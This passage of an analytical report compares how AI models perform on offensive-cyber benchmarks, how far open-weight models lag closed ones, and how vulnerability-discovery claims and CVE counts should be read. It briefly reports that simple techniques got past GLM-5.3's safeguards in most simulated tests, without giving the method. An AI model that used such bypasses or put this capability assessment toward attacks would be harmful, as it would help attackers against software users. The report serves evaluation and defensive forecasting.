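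A horizon also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is 16 minutes at 80% reliability, but the model can't necessarily do 80% of what a security expert does in 16 minutes. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

### Why saturation breaks the estimate

A fit can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it completes all of them, the data show that its horizon is long but set no upper limit on it.

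A model with an 85% chance of completing each of AISI's six longest tasks would complete all six 38% of the time if it tried each once, and a model with a 99% chance would do so 94% of the time. The first model may be close to its limit at 12 hours, the length of the longest task, while the second might still succeed on tasks that take a person weeks. After six successes, the curve fits well with either horizon. If a model never fails a task, the fit keeps improving as *h* grows, so no value of *h* is best.

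Mythos Preview reached this point on the long tasks, completing all six on every attempt even with AISI's low cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

The cap keeps the method usable but changes what it measures. If a model can complete a task with 20 million tokens but not with 2.5 million, its failure at the lower limit reflects how efficiently it uses tokens more than how difficult the task is. Newer models also gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so a fixed cap probably makes progress look slower than it is.

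AISI's corporate range gives a hint of where the uncapped horizon might be. The April version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on this range, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. That would fit a 50% horizon of 20 hours or a little more, but the result comes from a single task, and AISI excludes its ranges from the horizon calculation because it had only two.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, also concludes that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation and calls for tests with active defenders. The longer tasks needed to extend time horizons are expensive to make. Timing three experts on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and a good fit needs many such tasks. The Cyber-ECI does not need human completion times, so Epoch AI can extend it with any harder test that several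 models have taken. It is therefore more practical than time horizons for following the strongest models, although its units are harder to understand.

### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it once it is released. A closed model stays on its developer's systems, where the developer can monitor customers, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. The time between a closed model and the first open-weight model of similar ability is therefore the time defenders have to prepare.

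AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag in July 2026. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, which put it 4 months behind. On the ranges it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly 7 months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

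A lag of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other model in the study. V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the corporate range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already 7 months old and had not been among the strongest closed models for cyber tasks. V4-Pro's lag on the corporate range must therefore have been longer than 7 months.

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using a statistical method similar to the one behind the Cyber-ECI. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the Cyber-ECI itself. The top open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

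A newer AISI comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), found that Moonshot AI's latest open-weight model matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest range. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so the lag was about four and a half months, or nearly five counting to the release of Kimi's weights on 4 November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

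| Estimate | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, time horizons | GLM-5 | Position on the closed-model trend | 5.7 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, Cyber-ECI, October | GLM-5.3 | Position of the leading closed models | 6–7 months |
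| AISI, new ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.5–5 months |

The July estimate of 4–7 months and the October estimate of 6–7 months overlap, and they come from studies that used different models and tests. The rise therefore does not show that open-weight models fell further behind.

### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models tend to do best on the easier tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives CyberGym scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that test alone GLM-5.3 had no lag. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far below Mythos 5's 78.0% and slightly below CAISI's result for Mythos Preview, which was four months older.

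The average score can hide large differences in what models can do. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July model, 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution with any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. Its overall position on CAISI's scale was also very uncertain because it was estimated from this benchmark alone.

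A sudden jump in closed models' scores makes it ambiguous how far behind an open-weight model is. Suppose a closed model came out in February and a much stronger one in April, with none in between, and an open-weight model released in August scores halfway between the two. It is six months behind if the analyst counts from the last closed model it beat, but four months behind if counting from the first closed model to reach its score. Both rules are reasonable, and fitting a line through the closed models' scores gives a third answer between the two.

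A jump by the leading closed model also does not immediately lengthen the lag. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind because Opus 4.6 had reached its level 4 months earlier, and that would be true even if Mythos Preview had never existed. The jump lengthens the lag only if later open-weight models take unusually long to match it. AISI warned in July that its result could not be used to predict whether they would. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are the best evidence so far that they did not.

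The length of the gap depends on which dates are compared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. For the closed model's date, a defender with early access to Mythos Preview should count from April, but someone asking what criminals gain from an open-weight model might count from the release of the first closed model that ordinary customers could use.

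Those customers also get less than the tests suggest, because AISI and CAISI turn off system-level safeguards when they test closed models. Safeguards barely hindered the open-weight models in AISI's tests. An open-weight model six months behind on a benchmark may therefore already be more useful than the closed model to an attacker without special access. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had likewise found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-development tasks.

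Most comparisons give every model the same number of tokens, which ignores differences in price. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its range would cost about $85 at list prices for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, GLM-5.2 could have used nearly twice as many tokens as Opus, and V4-Pro about 70 times as many. More tokens would not help with steps that a model can't do, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the range. But on tasks where more tokens do help, the open-weight lag would be shorter at equal cost.

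Public benchmarks may have the opposite effect and make open-weight models look too good. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap in general ability by almost a factor of two. CAISI saw an example in software engineering, where GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private test CAISI had built. Most of the cybersecurity tests in the Cyber-ECI use public flaws, so the same problem could affect Barry's estimate.

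The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models lag more in cybersecurity than in other areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at 4 months since January 2026, shorter than the 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on cybersecurity, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than on general ability, where it matched one from December 2025.

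One possible reason for a longer lag in cybersecurity is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have been distilled from Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's answers would contain little on exploit development. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits.

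If so, the barrier did not last long. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than the company had expected. Two months of further training raised an open-weight model's ExploitBench score from less than half of Mythos Preview's to nearly the same level.

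### The newest models

The table gives scores for the main models released since April, and the last column names the organisation each score comes from. Small differences on ExploitBench mean little, because the organisations ran it in different ways.

| Model | Release in 2026 | CyberGym | ExploitBench | Source of ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 83.1% | 57.2% | CAISI |
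| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 81.8% | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 83.8% | 78.0% | eWeek |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | – | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | – | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 83.6% | 78.5% | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 84.5% | 54.4% | eWeek |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – | 100% | OpenAI, best of five attempts |

All the CyberGym scores fall within three points of each other, while the ExploitBench scores range from 21% to 100%. A developer's claim to lead on CyberGym is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better at exploiting software.

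Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills like exploit development. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Two weeks after Mythos 5 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten it on key benchmarks.

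GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks than on single exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusual because Moonshot AI deliberately made it worse at hacking. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so in log-odds the removal erased only about a quarter of the improvement. Part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag is therefore deliberate, and Moonshot could probably have released a model closer to the leading closed ones.

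*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models in general ability on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, but that does not mean it is level with the strongest closed models in cybersecurity, because Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

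Open-weight models keep becoming more capable even if their lag stays steady. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

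## Measuring the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities

The researchers who used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into exploits knew that each fix pointed to a flaw. Finding unknown flaws is harder to score, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Most of the evidence therefore comes from counts of the flaws that models have found in working software. Those counts depend on the model, but also on who ran the search, how much they spent and which flaws earlier searches had missed.

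### Why nobody has an answer key

Recall is the share of a program's flaws that a search finds, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the reports, but to measure recall they would need to know how many flaws the program has. A model that finds 20 flaws has a recall of 80% if the program has 25 flaws, but only 4% if it has 500.

The overlap between two searches of a program gives a rough estimate of how many flaws it has. Suppose one search finds 30 flaws, another finds 40, and 12 of the flaws turn up in both. The second search found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, the program has about 100. But the easy flaws tend to turn up in both searches, so the estimate is usually too low.

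Effort and luck also affect the count. If a model has a chance *q* of finding a particular flaw in one run, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as for pass@k. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per run, a thousand runs find the flaw 63% of the time. An older model with a tenth of that chance per run finds it about 10% of the time in a thousand runs, but matches the newer model in ten thousand. A bug report alone therefore doesn't show whether the flaw was found because the model was better or because it was run more times.

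Test designers can get a list of known flaws to score a model against by planting flaws in software, or by using old software whose flaws have since become public. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the second method at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered a high percentage of old Firefox flaws, but some of them may have been in its training data. The researchers then had it search the current version of Firefox, where any new flaw it found would be a real discovery, although nobody knew how many flaws there were to find.

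In June 2026, Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. It thought the closest was a private Anthropic test on OSS-Fuzz projects, in which a model has to find a flaw and then exploit it. The lowest level of success is a crash, which Mythos 5 caused 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. The gap between the Mythos models and Opus is much narrower here than on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview built 18 complete exploits and Opus 4.7 built none.

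Epoch AI's complaint now has at least a partial answer. CyberGym-E2E includes discovery, though the score for the whole task also depends on triggering and patching the flaw. Booz Allen tests discovery on only two programs, and Irregular's live targets change as people fix them. No fixed public test can use flaws that nobody knows about, so measuring their discovery still requires field evidence.

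### Firefox: 271 flaws against 22

Mozilla fixed 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found, most of them in version 148. In version 150, it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic has cited this as a more than tenfold increase, but the two searches were very different.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla, with its own pipeline |
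| Published extent | Two weeks; nearly 6,000 C++ files | Not published |
| Where it looked | The JavaScript engine first, then other areas | Files and functions chosen by staff and automated signals |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 180 |

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to more capable models and to Mozilla getting much better at using them. After fixing the flaws Anthropic reported in February, Mozilla's engineers built a harness on top of their existing automated-testing system. They ran many copies in parallel, each assigned to look for flaws in one file, and connected the output to the systems that remove duplicates and track fixes.

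Mozilla built all this with Opus 4.6, before it had Mythos Preview. In small trials, Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, including ways out of the browser's sandbox. Mozilla has not published the number, which would be a far better comparison than the 22.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and other models using the same tooling. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Apart from the 271 found by Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's own staff found 111. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same pipeline, and a third came from older techniques. In total, Mythos Preview found roughly 308 bugs and the other models found 37, a ratio of about eight to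 one.

Nobody outside Mozilla knows how many runs each model got, and a team with a new model would probably give it most of the work. The order of the searches favors Opus 4.6, which had the first chance at the easy flaws. On balance, the Firefox figures suggest that Mythos Preview was better at this work, but they don't show that the model itself was twelve times better.

It is also uncertain which version of the model Mozilla used. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* refers to "an early version" of Mythos Preview. If that was the early checkpoint AISI tested, the model Project Glasswing members received may have been better. Mozilla also wrote that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the change was in how many flaws were found and how quickly.

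Very little of this work would show up in a count of CVEs. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, and Firefox 150 had 316 of them under three CVEs.

### curl: one flaw, and then dozens more

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from curl, a data-transfer tool and code library that runs in phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview. He never received access, so someone else ran a scan for him and sent him the report on 6 May.

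The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, the curl team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug, which Epoch AI also counts as a false positive. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were wrong. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

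Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools (scanners from the companies AISLE and ZeroPath, and OpenAI's Codex Security) had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg pointed out that the first tools had easier bugs to find, and that curl was only one codebase. SecurityWeek suggested that the result might reflect curl's good security more than the model's limits.

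Epoch AI concluded more strongly that earlier models seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Later discoveries make it hard to believe that so little was left. By late May the curl team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the total number of security fixes had reached 215 with version 8.22.0, compared with 188 published CVEs at the time of the Mythos scan, and that the October release was about to add 22 more.

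In the five months after the scan, curl's developers fixed about 49 vulnerabilities, one of which the scan had found. Some of the others may have been in code written after May, but probably not most of them. The scan probably missed dozens of flaws that people using AI tools later found.

This weakens the curl result as evidence about the model. One run, with unknown cost and set-up, found one flaw out of perhaps 40 or 50. No one ran an older model on the same version of curl with the same effort, so the result can't show whether Mythos Preview was better or worse than an older model at finding the remaining flaws.

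One of the October flaws was the most serious in curl for years, a memory error that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the autumn, Stenberg credits Luna Tong at Anthropic, who found it with the company's new OSS Scanner. He doesn't know which model the scanner uses. He also credits AISLE with 35 curl CVEs over about a year, more than any other group or person has found.

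### Small models and chosen snippets

AISLE made a more direct challenge within days of the Mythos Preview announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reported that he and his colleagues had tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws Anthropic showcased, and that these models recovered much of the same analysis. He argued that the advantage in this field comes from the system around the model and the security expertise built into that system. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this view, as Anthropic does in the opposite one.

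*Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the main results. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Leading models are generally thought to be far larger. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

AISLE's researchers isolated the relevant code first, so the models did not have to search for these flaws. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the post, AISLE acknowledged that it gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints about the kind of mistake to look for, such as "consider wraparound behavior". The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* as small open models "hunt" the same bugs, is therefore misleading.

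Testing whether a model recognises a flaw in a chosen snippet also doesn't measure the work created by false alarms. A commenter in the *Small models also found* discussion counted 18 correct detections out of 18 in AISLE's results, but also 12 false positives out of 18. Suppose a model with those rates checks a codebase of 10,000 functions, ten of which have a flaw. It flags the ten flawed functions and about 6,660 sound ones. At 10,000 tokens per function and $0.11 per million tokens, the search costs $11, but someone then has to pick out the ten real flaws from 6,670 reports. The false-positive rate could be much lower on ordinary code than on AISLE's examples, and the search would be useful only if it were.

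AISLE responds that real systems supply this kind of context anyway, and this has some merit. Mozilla's pipeline points each run at a particular file, and a program could prompt a model to check every function in a codebase for wraparound errors. But AISLE's experiment did not measure how often a small model would wrongly flag the thousands of functions that have no such error.

Fort also replied to a critic in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay that made the point about hints. He called the tests on tiny models "toy experiments" and asked readers to look instead at AISLE's discoveries in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and curl. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD CVEs for AISLE and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. He adds that a University of California, Berkeley project that tracks AI discoveries ranks AISLE first in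 three of its eight categories.

Those discoveries are good evidence that a strong team can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. But they came from AISLE's whole system, including its staff and whatever models it uses, so AISLE's claim about *small* models still rests on the snippets. Three flaws each is also too few to rank the two sides, particularly when neither has published what it spent.

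### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Anthropic has published more data than anyone else on what happens to AI-generated findings. The figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, as updated on 2 November, and cover 12 months of scanning open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
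| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those judged valid |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 | |
| Total reported | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |
| Advisories assigned | 733 | |

Each group is not simply a subset of the one before. About 63% of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings, so the reports are not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. More than 4,000 valid findings had not reached maintainers. Some of these were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report others. The 733 advisories (230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories) outnumber the 629 patches because one finding can have both kinds and because either kind can come before the patch.

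Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines both candidates and valid findings broadly. A candidate is any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. A valid finding is one that a security firm considers real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. Already known flaws are not discoveries as defined here, so the share of reviewed findings that were new and useful must be somewhat below 94.2%. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

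Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck questioned an earlier version of the figure, Anthropic's claim in late August that 91.4% of reviewed findings were valid. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic's public ledger showed 245 findings withdrawn and only 202 fixed. However, Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one, and more than 2,000 other findings were still waiting for a fix, so these counts are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so those findings were correct but didn't help the software's users.

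The 94.2% figure cannot be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic's figures from May show that they were not, since its model had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical, but about 92% of the reviewed ones.

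If the 94.2% rate held for the rest, they would include about 29,800 more real flaws. At 50%, they would include 15,800. The dashboard doesn't show which is closer, and 94.2% could be too high or too low for the rest. Severe findings may be better supported than mild ones because the model did more work on them, or they may be wrong more often because more has to be true for them to be right. In May, Anthropic applied the results from reviewed findings to unreviewed ones and estimated that its scans were on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That estimate was more defensible because both groups had the same severity rating, but it still assumed that the reviewers had not started with the most convincing cases.

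The validity rate rose as the firms reviewed more findings, from 90.8% for the first 1,900 to an implied 95.7% for the 4,476 reviewed since. Newer models and better filtering may explain some of the increase.

curl provides a small check on the milder findings. In November, OSS Scanner sent Stenberg's team 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, called 36 "just bugs" and rejected four. A reviewer who asked whether the problems were real would score this batch at 91%, very close to Anthropic's figure. One who asked whether they were vulnerabilities would score it at 11%. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and other projects may be more lenient. Still, if the unreviewed candidates are like this batch, most of them describe real faults that no attacker could use.

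None of these figures compares one model with another. The dashboard combines the findings of several Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many candidates or valid findings came from each, or what the searches cost.

### How exploit skill lowers false positives

For years, maintainers complained mainly that AI bug reports were plausible but wrong. Mozilla tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as code reviewers, but false positives made them impractical on a large scale. A model that only reads code has no way to find out that it has misunderstood something.

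Modern harnesses let the model test whether a suspected flaw is real. The model writes an input that should trigger the flaw, runs the program and checks the result. If the program behaves normally, the model revises the input or abandons the hypothesis. Ben Asher and colleagues call the tool that confirms success a task verifier, and report that verifiers helped Opus 4.6 find its Firefox flaws. A human reviewer can then rerun the input that triggered the flaw, which is much quicker than following an argument about the code.

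Writing an input that demonstrates a flaw takes some of the same skill as writing an exploit. Suppose two models each form 1,000 hypotheses about a program, and the same 100 are correct. If the models report everything, 90% of the reports are false. If they report only what they can demonstrate, nearly all the false reports disappear. But if one model can demonstrate 20 of the real flaws and the other can demonstrate 70, the second appears about three and a half times better at discovery, although both identified the same 100.

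This may explain part of Mythos Preview's success in the field. Mozilla observed that newer models got better at both finding potential bugs and demonstrating them, but it has no separate figures for the two. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came mostly from fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, and that Cloudflare's team considered its false-positive rate better than human testers'. Neither company has published the rate.

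The distinction between noticing a flaw and demonstrating it may not matter much to defenders, since a flaw that a model notices but can't demonstrate is likely to get lost among the false alarms. It matters more for forecasting, because getting better at demonstrating flaws will keep raising the counts only until a model can demonstrate nearly everything it notices.

Requiring a working demonstration also doesn't filter out every report that isn't a vulnerability. OSS Scanner's reports on curl came with inputs meant to reproduce the problems, and the curl team still decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes a trend in which models combine curl's options in ways that no real application would. The program does misbehave in such cases, but only a person who knows how people use the software can judge whether an attacker could benefit.

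### What a fair comparison would need

Older models were already finding many flaws before Mythos Preview. By early March, Anthropic had used Claude to find more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. In three weeks of May, customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but they had also received free credits and had a new reason to look. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

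A direct test is not complicated to design:

1. Choose several codebases and freeze one version of each, so that neither model benefits from going first.
2. Give the old and new models the same harness, instructions and access to tools.
3. Give each the same budget and run the whole search several times, since one search may be lucky.
4. Mix the findings together, remove duplicates, and have reviewers judge them without knowing which model each came from.
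5. Count the distinct, previously unknown flaws that the maintainers accept, and publish the false positives and the cost as well.

The test can compare two models without a complete list of flaws. If one finds 60 and the other finds 20 in the same code, the first has found three times as many. Reviewers could also pool every flaw anyone has found in the frozen version and calculate each model's share, though a pool built mostly from one model's findings would favour that model.

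Giving the old and new models equal numbers of tokens would show which searches more efficiently, while equal spending is closer to what a defender or an attacker cares about. Testing at several budgets would be better than either comparison alone, because it would show whether extra spending could explain much of the rise in discoveries. It could if the old model catches up when given five times as much money, but not if the old model levels off early while the new one keeps finding flaws.

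The harness can also bias the result. A team that has spent months adapting its prompts to one model will probably get less from another, so each model should have a similar amount of tuning. In Booz Allen's experience, Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos once it had an attack harness, which suggests that the harness could matter as much as the choice of model.

Mozilla is well placed to run such a test. Its engineers say swapping models is trivial once the pipeline exists, and they could run Opus 4.6 with an equal budget on the version of Firefox that Mythos Preview searched. They would have to use models whose training data ended before the fixes became public.

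The computing cost would be modest. Running two models once on each of ten codebases would cost about $400,000 at the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, or 0.4% of the credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. Reviewing the findings would be harder. If each of the 20 searches produced 40 findings, reviewers would have 800 to check. The six firms that work for Anthropic together reviewed about 27 a day between late May and early November, so checking all 800 would take the six firms about a month.

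## Counting serious vulnerabilities month by month

The counts from Firefox, curl and Anthropic's dashboard each cover a limited set of programs and the work of a few teams. CVE records cover products of all kinds, no matter who found the flaws, so monthly counts can show whether disclosures are rising across the industry. In Epoch AI's data, serious CVEs (those rated high or critical) rose from 1,245 in November 2025 to 7,995 in November 2026. No known counting problem could produce a rise that large, but several affect its apparent size and start date.

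### How Epoch AI makes the count

Epoch AI works in four steps:

1. It takes every published record since January 2020 from the CVE Program's own list.
2. It assigns each record to the month of its publication date.
3. It looks for a CVSS score, using the CNA's own score if there is one and otherwise a score from a third party that the programme authorises to add data. If a record has scores under several versions of CVSS, Epoch AI uses version 4.0, then 3.1, then 3.0. A record with none of these has "unknown" severity.
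4. It adds up the records that score 7.0 or more, either for all CNAs or for 21 notable organisations.

Epoch AI counts vulnerabilities by publication date because the date of discovery often stays private. Its monthly counts therefore lag behind discovery.

The main alternative to the CNA's score is the one that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assigns. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* explains that NVD rates a roughly constant number of records each month however many come in, so a series built on its ratings would hide much of the rise. The CNA's score has its own drawback, since many CNAs rate their own products. The CVSS version also matters a little. As CNAs move to version 4.0, which can score the same flaw differently from earlier versions, some kinds of flaw may cross the 7.0 line without becoming more or less dangerous.

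The 21 notable organisations are four open-source projects or foundations (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL) and 17 large vendors. The vendors are the chip makers AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, the device makers Apple and Samsung, and eleven software, cloud and networking companies (Adobe, Amazon's AWS, Broadcom's VMware, Cisco, GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and SAP). Each organisation makes widely used software or hardware and has published at least 50 CVEs since 2020. Epoch AI uses this group to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. Because the group is fixed, new CNAs also can't raise the total.

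But the group is not typical of the industry. Seven of the 17 vendors were launch partners in Project Glasswing, as was the Linux Foundation, and Mozilla also had early access to Mythos Preview. The series is therefore good for spotting an early effect of the model, but it is a poor guide to how far that effect has spread. The count for all CNAs covers every organisation that publishes CVEs, though it also changes when the mix of those organisations does.

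Neither choice removes the noise caused by organizations assigning CVEs differently. Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the counts for 2024 and 2025. Mozilla lowers the counts when it groups hundreds of bugs under three CVEs.

### The 21 notable organisations

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, these organisations had never published more than about 490 serious CVEs in a month. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July, or 3.2 and 5.1 times the old record.

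When Epoch AI first analysed the June count, it put it at more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, which it then took to be about 440. CNAs and third parties kept scoring and amending the 2025 vulnerability entries, and enough of these were rated high or critical to raise that record to 490. The June count hardly changed. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* gave it as about 1,500 and repeated the 3.5 figure. With the revised record, the multiple is closer to three, and it could change again as people amend more entries.

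Poleg's count is a useful check on Epoch AI's. It covers 20 of the 21 organisations, because NVD's list of CNAs has no separate entry for AWS. It includes 2,363 serious CVEs for July 2026, compared with 433 for July 2025. Poleg uses only the severity that the CNA recorded, while Epoch AI fills in missing severities from third parties, so Poleg's total should be slightly lower. Both counts depend on what the same organisations chose to publish, so any fault in those records would affect both.

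In Poleg's figures, critical records rose from 63 to 703, and their share of the vendors' serious CVEs rose from 15% to 30%. The monthly totals were already climbing in February, two months before the announcement.

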